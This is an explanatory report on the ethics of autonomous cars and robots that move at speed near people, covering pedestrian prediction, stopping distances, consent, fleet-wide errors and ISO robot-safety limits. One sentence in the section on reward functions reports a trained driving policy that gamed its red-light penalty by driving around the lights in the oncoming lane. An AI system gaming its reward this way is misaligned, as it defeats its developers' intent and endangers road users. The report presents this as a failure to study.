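# The ethics of AI systems that move at speed among people

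## What these systems are and how they decide

The ethics of fast-moving machines concerns how cars, robots and other machines that steer by machine learning should act near people, and who is responsible for the harm they cause. For example, an automated car approaches a marked crosswalk in a city at 25 miles an hour. A pedestrian walks up, puts one foot on the road and stops. She may be letting the car pass, waiting for a sign that it will stop, or looking for a friend on the other side. The car has no driver she can make eye contact with. Within a second or two, it will brake, slow down, steer around her or carry on.

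### From the sensors to the brakes

In that time the car senses, predicts, plans and acts, and it repeats this loop many times a second. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving software in a simulator that advances in steps of a tenth of a second. A car at 25 miles an hour covers a little over a metre in each step.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses three kinds of sensor to detect what is around its cars, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Lidar uses laser light to measure distance and capture the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. A detailed stored map supplies whatever seldom changes, so the computer can devote its processing to what is new, such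 as a person with one foot on the road.

Predicting what pedestrians will do is the hard step at a crosswalk. Software that forecasts people's paths from their past movement assumes that movement is continuous, so it has little information about someone who is standing still. *VLM-VPI* (2026), a paper on encounters between automated cars and pedestrians, attributes a good deal of unnecessary braking to this problem. Pedestrians decide whether to give way before their movements show it, and a car that cannot detect the decision brakes for everyone near its path, including people who have already decided to wait. Current systems apply the same logic to all pedestrians, although children are less predictable and accept shorter gaps in traffic, and older people take longer to decide. How unnecessary the braking is depends partly on whose convenience is considered, since a pedestrian who is still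 undecided is probably better off with a car that stops for everyone.

The pedestrian is making predictions too. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) brings together studies finding that pedestrians often take a low approach speed as a sign that a vehicle is yielding, and a stop well short of the crosswalk as a stronger sign. With a human driver, she could check her guess against a nod or a wave. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) points out that a fully automated vehicle removes those cues, which may raise the danger to pedestrians, who are vulnerable road users (people in traffic without a vehicle body around them). She then has to rely mostly on how the car slows down.

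In the third step, a planner turns the forecasts into a trajectory, a path with a speed at each point. The candidates here might be to hold speed, to slow and be ready, to stop short of the line, or to swing wide. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned component that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own trajectory. A separate onboard layer then checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and intervenes if the trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. The system also contains a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, which helps with unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle or a police officer's hand signals. This model comes closest to deliberation, but Waymo says models of this type are too slow for real-time control, so it provides information to the faster component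 and does not control the car directly.

The car still has decisions to make after it stops. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a paper on improving driving models together with their training data, discusses a scene in which a pedestrian is crossing close ahead, with parked cars on one side and approaching vehicles on the other. The car should stay in its lane and yield. If the pedestrian has almost finished crossing and turns back, the car should keep yielding, because she could step into its path just as it starts to move. Before setting off, it should also check between the parked cars for a second pedestrian.

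### Written rules and learned policies

A programmer could write a rule for the crosswalk: if a person is on or near it, stop before the line. Anyone can read that rule, dispute what "near" means and change it. A learned policy is also a rule that leads from sensor input to action, but the system acquired it by training and nobody wrote it line by line. The policies of Sisask and colleagues are small for the field, yet each has about 600,000 numerical parameters. Their software receives positions, sizes and speeds but no label that separates people from vehicles, so any special treatment of pedestrians has to emerge from those measurements. To find out how such a policy treats a hesitating pedestrian, an engineer mostly has to run it and watch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* says that machine-learning systems are typically opaque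 even to experts, who may not know what pattern a system has found.

Real cars mix the two approaches in different proportions. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the traditional modular design, which has separate stages for perception, prediction and planning, with end-to-end systems that map raw sensor data straight to driving actions. Modular systems are easier to inspect and debug, but end-to-end systems scale better. Waymo cites the risk of "black box failures" as its reason for rejecting a pure end-to-end design and for having a checking layer. That layer also uses machine learning, so it is not simply a rulebook on top of a policy.

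The conduct of a learned policy has three sources, and developers can combine them.

A reward function gives a policy's behavior a numerical score, and training adjusts the policy to raise that score. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), for instance, a simulated driver gains 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 each time it collides or leaves the road. Other researchers use many more terms, which *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) relates to safety, reaching the goal, comfort and following rules.

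Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human behavior. For a car, that means producing the path the driver took, given the camera footage. Waymo relied heavily on recordings of manual driving in the past, though its driverless cars have since supplied far more miles than its human drivers did. A policy that imitates drivers can learn their bad habits along with their good ones.

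Preference learning trains a reward function on people's choices between pairs of outcomes or actions, which suits situations with several acceptable answers. Xu and colleagues collected similar judgements by asking experts to score three possible five-second trajectories from 0 to 10 in rare and difficult scenes. Comparing a system's path only with the recorded one would have penalised other reasonable paths. They used the scores to test driving systems, but developers can also train on such judgements.

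None of the three guarantees that a system will behave as its developers intended. For example, Sisask and colleagues trained one policy that avoided the red-light penalty by driving around the lights in the oncoming lane.

### Law, custom, norm and moral requirement

Whichever source they use, developers need some standard of good conduct at the crosswalk, and it is easy to run several standards together.

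Section 21950 of the California Vehicle Code requires a driver to yield to a pedestrian who is crossing within a marked crosswalk. The driver must also use due care, the caution that others may fairly demand of someone whose activity can hurt them, which here includes slowing down as much as the pedestrian's safety requires. The pedestrian may not suddenly step into the path of a vehicle so close that it is an immediate hazard, or hold up traffic unnecessarily. The section does not specify whether a woman who has put one foot on the road and stopped is "crossing", but the driver seems to owe her due care either way, because her foot is in the crosswalk.

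Custom is what people in a place usually do, whether or not they ought to. Shaon, Schneider and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration of Pedestrian Assertiveness and Its Association with Driver Yielding Behavior*, filmed two crosswalks in Madison and Milwaukee, Wisconsin, and sorted 179 encounters by how assertively the pedestrian behaved. Drivers yielded to 71% of those who walked out without stopping, 30% of those who stopped but watched the traffic from the street or the edge of the kerb, and 3% of those who stood further back or paid no attention. Both sites were near universities and the cameras ran around midday, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere or at other times. The hesitating pedestrian belongs in the middle group, so a car that followed this custom would usually drive past her, even though Wisconsin law also requires drivers to yield.

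A norm is a shared expectation about how people ought to act, and it can survive a custom that goes against it. In a survey for the Wisconsin Department of Transportation, only 36% of respondents thought that local drivers yield at marked crosswalks on major four-lane roads. Observers on major roads in Milwaukee saw drivers yield on 60 of 364 occasions. But the survey respondents were predicting what drivers do, and someone who expects drivers to speed past may still think they should stop. If she resents a driver who does not stop, and is not just surprised, she is applying a norm.

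Moral requirements apply regardless of the law, local habit or what people generally expect. For example, Shaon and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that drivers yield more often to white pedestrians. Where this custom exists, it gives nobody a reason to build a car that follows it.

These standards conflicted publicly in San Francisco in late 2024. Ionescu (2024) reported in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* that Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars driving past as he tried to cross his street at a marked crosswalk. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo answered that its cars consider "signals of pedestrian intent" such as forward motion, along with the speed and proximity of other vehicles, and might not stop if cars alongside do not. Fowler replied that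 the law requires them to stop. Waymo was describing something close to the Wisconsin custom and Fowler was citing the statute, but neither answer settles what the car owed him.

### Ethical decisions by machines that may understand nothing

In this report, an ethical decision is a choice that affects the harm or risk people face, or the respect they receive. Risk is the probability of a harm to a given person multiplied by its severity. The definition of an ethical decision does not assume that the machine understands ethics, or anything else. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of the use of AI and robots would apply equally well if these systems were merely the latest form of automation.

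By this definition, the car makes many ethical decisions at the crosswalk. Braking hard lowers the pedestrian's risk but may raise the risk to the passenger and to any driver behind. If the car creeps forward until she steps back onto the kerb, nobody gets hurt, but she still has grounds for complaint.

People make some of these decisions long before the drive. Under the simple reward function above, a simulated driver that hits something once and then arrives scores a quarter of a point more than one that stays where it is. Those weights were for a simulator, where a collision does no harm. But whoever sets the weights in any reward function that counts both collisions and progress is choosing how much progress makes up for a collision.

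A self-driving car makes routine choices of speed and distance at every crosswalk, and those choices put people at risk even when the right answer is obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a question as an ethical problem only if we do not readily know the right answer. That is a sensible way to choose topics for philosophers, but it would leave out many of the choices that fast-moving machines make.

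### The machines in use, and who watches them

Robotaxis are the most visible fast-moving machines of 2026. Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch story, later put the service at 15 markets and more than 500,000 paid rides a week, and listed Tesla, Zoox and Motional as competitors. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October, and Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relays a report from unnamed sources that the company wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. The other form of automated driving is driver assistance, in which software steers a private car and controls its speed while the owner keeps watch.

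Away from the road, typical factory and warehouse robots are fast but follow a fixed script, so they count as fast-moving machines in this report's sense only once a learned policy steers them. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) lists newer machines that deliver packages, patrol public spaces and care for people in homes for the elderly. Humanoid robots have begun to run, and *Meet 'Ace,' the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that one beat the human world record for the half-marathon at a robot race in Beijing in April. The article is mainly about a table tennis robot that Sony trained to play against elite athletes.

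For any of these machines, it matters whether a person is supervising. In supervised operation, someone watches and must take over when the machine errs. In driverless operation, the system drives without anyone in the vehicle responsible for supervising it. Engineers number the levels of automation, and driver assistance is usually level 2 while robotaxis are level 4. Waymo maintains that improving driver assistance is not enough to reach driverless operation safely, though it has an interest in that claim because its own system was built to be driverless.

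The distinction applies to how a car is running on a given day, since the same car can run both ways. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, separates the two. Of 89 police-reportable Waymo crashes, 64 happened in driverless operation and the rest under supervision, where a human may have prevented a crash or contributed to one. Over about 50 million driverless miles, the cars' crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

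That is good evidence about crashes, but it doesn't cover the pedestrian who gave up and stepped back onto the kerb, because her experience would not appear in a police report. This raises two questions. Why do machines that move at speed among people raise ethical demands that slower or purely digital systems do not? Can a learned system adapt its behaviour to the situation and to the norms of the people around it, and should it?

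## Why speed among people creates distinct ethical demands

The argument that fast-moving machines raise ethical demands of their own has five premises:

1. The harm is bodily and often irreversible, and the energy of an impact grows with the square of speed.
2. Events move faster than any person can intervene.
3. What would be a reflex in a human driver follows, in a machine, from choices that designers made beforehand, so other people can judge it as a policy.
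4. The same policy runs in thousands of machines, so a single error repeats.
5. The people nearby have not agreed to the risk.

Most of these features are found elsewhere too. A human driver can kill a bystander who never agreed to the risk, and trading software acts faster than its supervisors can. The argument is that fast-moving machines combine all five features, so their makers have a duty to justify to the public, before anyone gets hurt, how the machines will act.

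### Speed, energy and stopping distance

A moving car's energy is proportional to its mass and to the square of its speed, so a car at 50 km/h is two-thirds faster than at 30 km/h but carries 2.8 times the energy. The car's mass makes little difference to a pedestrian it hits, because any car is so much heavier than she is that the impact brings her to roughly the car's speed.

Speed among people matters ethically because it leaves less time for anyone to prevent harm. Perlo and colleagues argue that AI systems with bodies can cause immediate physical damage more easily than purely virtual ones. They give the example of a peacekeeping robot whose bias leads it to injure an innocent passer-by, which nobody can undo. Software without a body can also kill, for instance by miscalculating a drug dose, and a slow industrial press can crush a hand. In many such cases someone still has time to act,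 as when a pharmacist queries the dose. The difference is one of degree, though, because an insulin pump that doses its wearer automatically has no pharmacist to check it.

The amount of time depends on the stopping distance, which has two parts. The car first travels without slowing during the reaction time, the delay between an event and the start of the response. It then brakes over a distance equal to the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. The table is based on assumed reaction times of 1.5 seconds for a human driver and 0.3 seconds for an automated car, and an assumed deceleration of 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

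| Speed | Reaction time | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1.5 s | 12.5 m | 5.0 m | 17.5 m |
| 30 km/h | 0.3 s | 2.5 m | 5.0 m | 7.5 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.5 s | 20.8 m | 13.8 m | 34.6 m |
| 50 km/h | 0.3 s | 4.2 m | 13.8 m | 17.9 m |

(Rounding accounts for the odd tenth.)

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. A human driver hits her at full speed, because the car covers those 15 metres before the driver reacts. An automated car reacts sooner, so it has almost 11 metres left for braking and hits her at about 23 km/h, with about a fifth of its original energy. At 30 km/h, the human driver would hit her at about 21 km/h and the automated car would stop well short of her.

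So a faster reaction reduces harm, provided that the car recognises the danger straight away, which is doubtful when someone is standing still with one foot on the road. But the table shows that an automated car at 50 km/h needs almost the same distance to stop as a human driver at 30 km/h. An operator could use the whole gain to drive faster and still claim to match a careful human. That claim would be roughly fair to the woman at 15 metres, but not to someone who steps out 4 metres ahead, because neither car would have begun to brake before hitting them and the faster one would hit with 2.8 times the energy.

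### When nobody can intervene

A safety driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds could not have helped the woman at 15 metres either. The car could instead warn its driver earlier. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) cites American road-design guidance that allows drivers 200 to 400 metres at 100 km/h, or 7 to 14 seconds, to perceive an unusual situation and react. This is an upper limit, because the guidance covers complex manoeuvres such as approaching a toll booth, but crashes can develop with far less notice.

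Drivers who rely on automation also stop watching. Goodall describes a test-track study in which people in semi-automated cars turned their heads away and read more than a comparison group did, although countermeasures helped somewhat. More sensitive alarms could make this worse. When a driver approaches a queue at high speed and swings into an empty turning lane, the sensor data can look just like a near crash. A driver who gets enough false alarms will start to ignore them. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) warns that handing control back to the driver under severe time pressure "might quickly amount to no decision."

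People have other ways to limit or stop what a machine does. A city can cap its speed and a company can ground its fleet, but these measures work before or after an incident, not during it. An engineer can fit a stop button, but the person in danger may not be able to press it in time, and some machines fall when switched off. Trading software also acts too fast for people to intervene, but an exchange can cancel a mistaken trade, while no one can reverse a physical injury that way.

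*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) treats accepting risk and dividing it between people as ethical decisions, and predicts that human drivers will be unable to oversee those decisions. The premise about intervention therefore holds for the last second or two, but it does not show that machines are beyond human control. People control machines mainly through earlier decisions, which are open to criticism.

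### Reflexes and decisions made in advance

Human drivers facing a crash must decide what to do quickly, under great stress and with little forethought. Goodall argues that an automated car's choice comes from logic that people developed months or years earlier. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen notes that people can therefore program the car in advance with principles for distributing risk, whereas with human drivers they could only assess a decision made under pressure.

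Goodall shows where such a principle would enter the software. For each trajectory X that the car could take, it would list the possible outcomes x and add up

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

where P is the probability of an outcome if the car takes that trajectory and s is its severity. Estimating the probabilities is the hardest technical task. Severity is the hardest moral one, because it puts death, injury and damaged property on one scale. Whoever sets that scale does so at a desk, with time to think and colleagues to consult.

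This changes what counts as an excuse. SIDO Lyon's *VR for Assessing Ethical Decisions in Traffic*, a post that draws on the philosophers Gogoll and Müller, observes that we typically do not blame a driver for a bad choice made in a fraction of a second with incomplete knowledge. The human driver in the example above can truthfully say there was no time. The automated car starts braking after 0.3 seconds and reaches the woman about a second later. If its planner runs ten times a second, it chooses a trajectory about ten more times before the impact. The faster reaction reduces her injuries, but lack of time no longer excuses a bad choice, and the designers had months beforehand to decide how the car should respond.

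The contrast with human drivers is only partial, because we already judge them for choices they make in advance. Someone who drives past a school at 50 km/h chose that speed before any child ran out, and could hardly call the result a reflex. Automation extends that judgement to how the vehicle responds in the last second, which we used to leave out.

Two philosophers doubt that a self-driving car has much to decide in the last second before a crash. Nyholm (2023) reports in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* that Johannes Himmelreich argues a car going too fast to avoid a crash is also going too fast to make a meaningful choice, so nobody can program one. Rebecca Davnall argues that if the car is working normally and someone is within its braking distance, braking hard is always safest. Goodall disagrees with Davnall, at least at highway speeds,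 where he says that combining braking with swerving is often more effective.

The premise does not depend on cases in which a car chooses whom to hit. Even if Himmelreich and Davnall are both right, "always brake hard" is still a policy that someone adopted in advance, and so is the speed at which the car approached. Engineers call a position from which every possible path leads to a collision an inevitable collision state. For a car that can only brake, this zone extends ahead as far as its stopping distance, so designers influence the zone's length every time they set a speed.

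Learned policies are a more serious difficulty. Goodall was writing in 2014 about programmers who write the logic themselves. If nobody wrote the policy line by line, it seems odd to say that designers decided what the car would do at 15 metres, a case they may never have considered. But they did choose the reward function or the training recordings, set the tests that the policy had to pass, and decide to put it on the road. Those choices make them answerable for something, though how to divide responsibility for harm is a further question. Engineers can also run a learned policy through the same scene a thousand times with small variations, which nobody can do with a driver's reflexes. The designers may not know how the car will treat a hesitating pedestrian, but they can test this before the car is on the road.

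*A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* proposes that developers make such choices explicit by writing an ethics assurance case, a structured argument that their design and safety decisions reflect a stated ethical position. For a crosswalk, they would state how much the car slows for someone who might cross, and why. Outsiders could then dispute the choice, though documenting it would not make it right.

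### One policy in thousands of machines

Waymo provides 500,000 rides a week, so a fault that showed up once in 100,000 rides would occur about five times a week. A human driver making ten trips a day would take 27 years to make 100,000 trips.

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, expects this kind of repetition to spread beyond cars. Traditional factory automation relied on machines built for one job, so improvements mostly stayed local. Newer robots share general models, and a change to a model could reach many kinds of machine through software updates. Liu calls this a structural potential, not an established result, since most such robots are still in research, pilots or early commercial use. Installation, certification and maintenance also slow this spread.

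Shared software also has an advantage. Nyholm recounts that after one of Google's experimental cars collided with a bus in 2016, the company promised to update its cars' software to better predict how buses move. There is no comparable way to teach every human driver a lesson from one crash. Human errors also repeat, as when drivers use their phones.

Human drivers usually don't all make the same mistake. A woman who walks with an unusual gait encounters hundreds of different drivers, and most of them will see that she is about to cross. If automated cars share a policy that misreads her gait, she faces the same error at every crossing where those cars operate. Her risk of being hit could rise even as the average crash rate falls. An update that fixes this error could also introduce another one throughout the fleet overnight.

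Repetition can make a fleet safer or more dangerous, depending largely on how quickly its operator finds faults and how it tests repairs. The operator therefore has a stronger duty than any individual driver to look for faults, including those that affect too few people to show up in the averages.

### Table tennis players and pedestrians

Sony AI's table tennis robot, Ace, is a good test of the premise about consent because it is extremely fast and the people facing it have agreed to be there. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) reports a delay of 20.2 milliseconds from sensing to action, compared with roughly 230 for elite players. A car at 50 km/h travels 3.2 metres in 230 milliseconds and 28 centimetres in 20.2 milliseconds. The comparison with cars is limited, since Ace only has to detect one small ball in a prepared room, while a car has to interpret a street.

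Nine cameras locate the ball 200 times a second to within millimetres. Three more vision systems measure its spin up to 700 times a second, using sensors that respond only to changes in the scene. A learned policy then controls an arm with eight joints. The project's leader, Peter Dürr, says in Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026) that eight was the minimum for competitive shots. Three joints position the racket, two angle it and three provide the shot's speed and strength.

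Ace learned its rally policy entirely through reinforcement learning (training on a reward function) in a simulator. During training, a second network, the critic, evaluated the policy's actions using perfect information about the simulated game. The policy received only the kind of sensor readings it would get in a real match, and it gradually learned to anticipate the ball from those.

Dürr and colleagues tested the table tennis robot Ace under official rules in April 2025 and published the results in Nature a year later. Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026) reports that Ace won three of five matches against elite players, who trained for 20 hours a week on average, and lost both matches against professionals. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* reports that it won 7 of 13 individual games against the elite players and 1 of 7 against the professionals. Robohub's *Sony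 AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) adds that it returned more than 75% of balls at spins of up to 450 radians per second, or about 72 turns per second, and reacted to balls that bounced off the net, which are rare and hard to simulate.

Ace then improved quickly. In December 2025 it beat three of four new opponents and lost only to one of the two professionals among them. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) covers nine sessions against eight professionals between February and April 2026. Ace won at least one match against seven of the eight. Five sessions were internal assessments without external umpires. In the other four, Ace lost no match to Miyuu Kihara, then ranked 26th in the world, or to the Olympic medallist Miu Hirano, but it won only a third of its matches against one man and half against another. These are Sony's own figures, though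 the umpired matches give them some independent support.

The matches against Ace, Sony's table tennis robot, raise little ethical difficulty, even though nobody could veto a stroke once it had begun. The professionals volunteered, knew the rules, stood on the far side of a table and could stop playing. Early players wore helmets, pads and glasses, and Sony removed some of this protection only after testing and safety certification. The pedestrian at the crosswalk has none of these protections and has not volunteered to test a robot.

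A match and a street also call for opposite behavior from a machine. Sony trained Ace to aim left, right or down the middle with three kinds of spin, and varied these during matches to make it less predictable. Hirano said that she had no idea what the robot was thinking, which made it very hard to play. That is a fair advantage in a match, but a pedestrian's safety depends on being able to guess what a car will do. Dürr suggests that Ace's techniques could serve "safety-critical physical domains", but using them among people would require predictability as well as speed.

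*Mutual Benefit* (2024) examines what consent could mean for people outside a test vehicle. Riders can give informed consent before they get in, but a company cannot ask every member of the public whom the car might injure. When an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, she was crossing the street and had not chosen to take part in Uber's tests. Emergency medicine researchers face a similar problem with unconscious patients. American rules neither forbid their research nor assume blanket consent, and *Mutual Benefit* proposes an equivalent for test vehicles, in which a community consents after developers share enough data for an informed decision.

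Nobody asked pedestrians to accept human drivers either. If automated cars injure fewer people, as IIHS's figures for Waymo suggest, a pedestrian might reasonably prefer them. That is a good reason to allow the cars, but it does not mean she has agreed to them. Ordinary traffic is also roughly reciprocal in a way that a robotaxi fleet is not. Most adults who face danger from other people's driving also create some by driving themselves, and a driver usually risks some injury in a crash. Children and people who cannot drive do not benefit from that exchange, so it cannot justify ordinary traffic to everyone.

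Requiring each bystander's consent would ban ambulances as well as robotaxis. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) proposes a more workable requirement, that a road user's exposure to risk reflect vulnerability, voluntariness and consent. A community vote could stand in for individual consent, but it would still bind the people who voted against it. However, a city can ask one company for its data and refuse it permission to operate, which it cannot do with a hundred thousand separate drivers. Consent is therefore a weak basis for treating machines as special, though it better supports asking more of their operators.

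### Lifts, trains and airbags

A sceptic can accept all of this and deny that it is new. A car's airbag inflates within a few hundredths of a second of a crash, too fast for anyone to stop it. Engineers chose the trigger in advance, and manufacturers put the same design in huge numbers of cars. In the 1990s, American airbags killed some children and small adults, and the children, at least, had not agreed to the risk. The airbag satisfies all five premises. Driverless trains and lifts satisfy most of them, and society managed those with engineering standards, inspections and liability law. On this view, automated driving needs better engineering and creates no distinct ethical demands.

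Perlo and colleagues concede that researchers have studied robot safety for decades and that the term "embodied AI" is partly marketing. But they argue that existing robot rules are poorly suited to highly autonomous, continuously learning systems.

A lift travels in a shaft that keeps people out, and engineers can list most of what it will encounter and test it against the list. Nobody can do that for a street, where a pedestrian may stop, turn back, chase a dog or wave the car on. A road vehicle also has more ways to respond than an airbag controller, which inflates a bag in a crash, with some adjustment for the occupant in modern designs. Goodall notes that vehicles on guided tracks can avoid collisions in only one dimension, whereas a road vehicle can predict several paths and select one. Nyholm quotes Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote about driverless trains in 2009 and expected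 hard moral choices to become more likely as traffic grew more complex.

A second difference is that Ace's policy is learned and can include habits nobody intended, whereas an airbag can have a hidden defect but does not learn. Ace tends to hit the ball earlier after the bounce than human players do, even when it would do better to move back. Dürr says that this behaviour "just emerged" and that his team does not particularly like it. The team also did not discover that its simulation overestimated air resistance on very fast shots until stronger opponents played them. In table tennis, the team can wait for a better opponent to expose such problems because the result is a lost point, but developers of a car cannot responsibly wait for a pedestrian to expose them.

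The ethical demands grow as a machine takes over more of the choices a driver would have made, such as how fast to approach, how much room to leave, and whether to wait for someone who has not made up her mind. Automatic emergency braking can use learned vision in ordinary streets, but it mostly looks like another safety device because it does one thing and leaves the rest to the driver.

An airbag meets all five premises, so they are not enough to set fast-moving machines apart. A narrower claim still holds for machines that choose among many actions in places where designers cannot list the situations in advance, and that follow policies whose effects on behavior the designers partly discover afterwards. When such a machine moves fast, no one has time to correct a bad choice. A shuttle that used learned software but moved slowly along a fenced lane would raise few of these ethical demands,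 even if its software were just as hard to interpret.

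## Limiting speed and force instead of relying on judgement

Engineers could extend the approach of the slow shuttle in its fenced lane by making every machine near people incapable of serious harm. Such a machine would need no ethical discretion, and nobody would have to work out how its learned policy would treat a hesitating pedestrian. Physical limits are also easier to check, because an inspector can measure a distance or a force directly but can only sample the behaviour of a learned policy.

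Engineers have taken this idea furthest with factory robots. Traditional industrial arms work in guarded cells that keep people out. For arms that share a workspace with people, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, in 2016. Its two main techniques are keeping the robot far enough from people that it can always stop in time, and allowing contact but capping its force.

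### Keeping a distance

Under separation monitoring, a robot must be able to stop before a person can reach it. ISO/TS 15066 gives the minimum distance between them as

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a worker walks towards an arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards her at 1 m/s. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives one robot's reaction time to a stop command as 0.1 seconds and its time to come to rest as 0.43 seconds. The example uses those times and steady braking. The last three values are assumptions, because they depend on the sensors.

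| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | distance the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × 0.53 = 84.8 cm |
| S_r | distance the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 10 cm |
| S_s | distance the robot moves while braking | ½ × 1 × 0.43 = 21.5 cm |
| C | how far someone can reach into the sensor's field before it detects them | 10 cm |
| Z_d | uncertainty about the person's position | 5 cm |
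| Z_r | uncertainty about the robot's position | 5 cm |
| S_p | minimum distance | 136.3 cm |

If the robot moves at half the speed and decelerates at the same rate, it stops in half the time and the minimum distance falls to about 81 centimetres. A robot that slows down as someone approaches can therefore keep working. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives a similar distance, about 80 centimetres, for a small arm moving at half a metre per second.

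The simplest way to enforce the distance is a light curtain, which stops the robot when someone crosses it. If the system tracks the person continuously, the robot can start again once she steps back. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that let the robot keep working with someone about 20 centimetres away by calculating everywhere the robot and the person could be in the next moment. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) assigns the monitoring to observer systems outside the robot. An outside monitor can stop the arm whatever its policy has learned.

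The largest term in the example is the distance the person walks, which depends on an assumption about her speed. Bricher and Müller (2025) explain in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* that engineers who cannot measure a person's speed must assume 1.6 m/s at distances above half a metre and 2 m/s at shorter distances. A child running at 3 m/s would cover 159 centimetres while the robot in the example reacted and stopped, so she could reach the arm before it stopped moving.

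### Capping force and pressure

Force limiting allows a moving robot to touch someone, provided that the contact stays below set values for each region of the body. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how engineers convert such a value into a speed limit. They treat the body region as a spring of stiffness k, which has absorbed energy F²/2k when the force reaches F. The collision can supply energy ½μv², where v is the closing speed and μ combines the effective masses of the robot and the body region (the mass of each that takes part in the impact) according to 1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h. Setting the two energies equal gives

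v_max = F / √(μk)

Suppose the force limit is 150 newtons, the stiffness is 45,000 newtons per metre, and the effective masses are 6 kg for the robot and 3 kg for the body region. These are round numbers for illustration, not values from the specification. The reduced mass μ is then 2 kg, so the robot may move at up to 0.5 m/s, and contact at that speed involves 0.25 joules. Halving the permitted force would halve the permitted speed, as would a body region four times as stiff. Engineers must limit pressure as well as force, because a sharp edge concentrates the same force on less skin.

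*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group at the engineers' association IEEE, describes the limits as set at the onset of pain. These limits are cautious, since most contacts that begin to hurt do no lasting damage, but they make robots slow. According to Bricher and Müller, engineers often take the lowest speed limit that any possible collision would require and apply it throughout the robot's workspace, even when a collision is unlikely.

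Bricher and Müller tried to recover some of the lost speed. They used a camera and neural networks to locate people or individual parts of their bodies, and adjusted the robot's speed to whichever part was closest. In a screw-driving task, this cut the cycle time by up to 15% compared with conventional safety technology. They present the work as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system. Their design also brings back a problem that the limits were meant to avoid, because the worker's safety depends partly on a neural network correctly distinguishing her hand from her head. That distinction is unnecessary if the robot always moves slowly enough to be safe for the most sensitive body part.

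### What ISO 10218 covers

ISO (2025) moved most of ISO/TS 15066 into a revision of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its installation and use in a particular application. The revision also divides robots into two classes. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, explains that Class I robots are too weak to pose a significant hazard, and that their control systems have to meet lower requirements. This division applies the argument for constraint, since robots this weak do not need such reliable controls.

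The revised standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" because, according to ISO, only an application can be collaborative, since safety depends on the task as well as the arm. An arm that can safely hand someone a sponge may be dangerous when handing them a knife. This is awkward for general-purpose robots, which might do both in the same hour.

The standard applies only to workplaces that admit working adults and exclude the public. ISO's (2025) summary of Part 2 excludes service robots, consumer products and the hazards of mounting a robot on a mobile platform. This restriction suits the separation formula, which assumes that people move at 1.6 m/s. That is reasonable in a factory, where an employer can train staff and forbid them to run, but a shop has no such control over its customers' children.

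### When cutting the power is dangerous

Both techniques depend on the robot being safe once it has stopped. An arm bolted to the floor usually is, but a humanoid has to use power to stay upright. Locking the joints does not solve the problem, because engineers have to assume a locked pose is unstable. Prather and Keller's study group collected data on more than 160 humanoid models and found that they averaged 163 centimetres in height and 66 kilograms in weight.

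When an average humanoid falls and its centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 500 joules, roughly 2,000 times the energy in the contact example above. Much of that energy would go into the floor and the robot, but limiting the motors does not reduce the total. Prather and Keller warn that a falling humanoid could trap a toddler or an elderly person underneath. Someone who presses the emergency stop to protect one person could therefore injure another if the robot falls.

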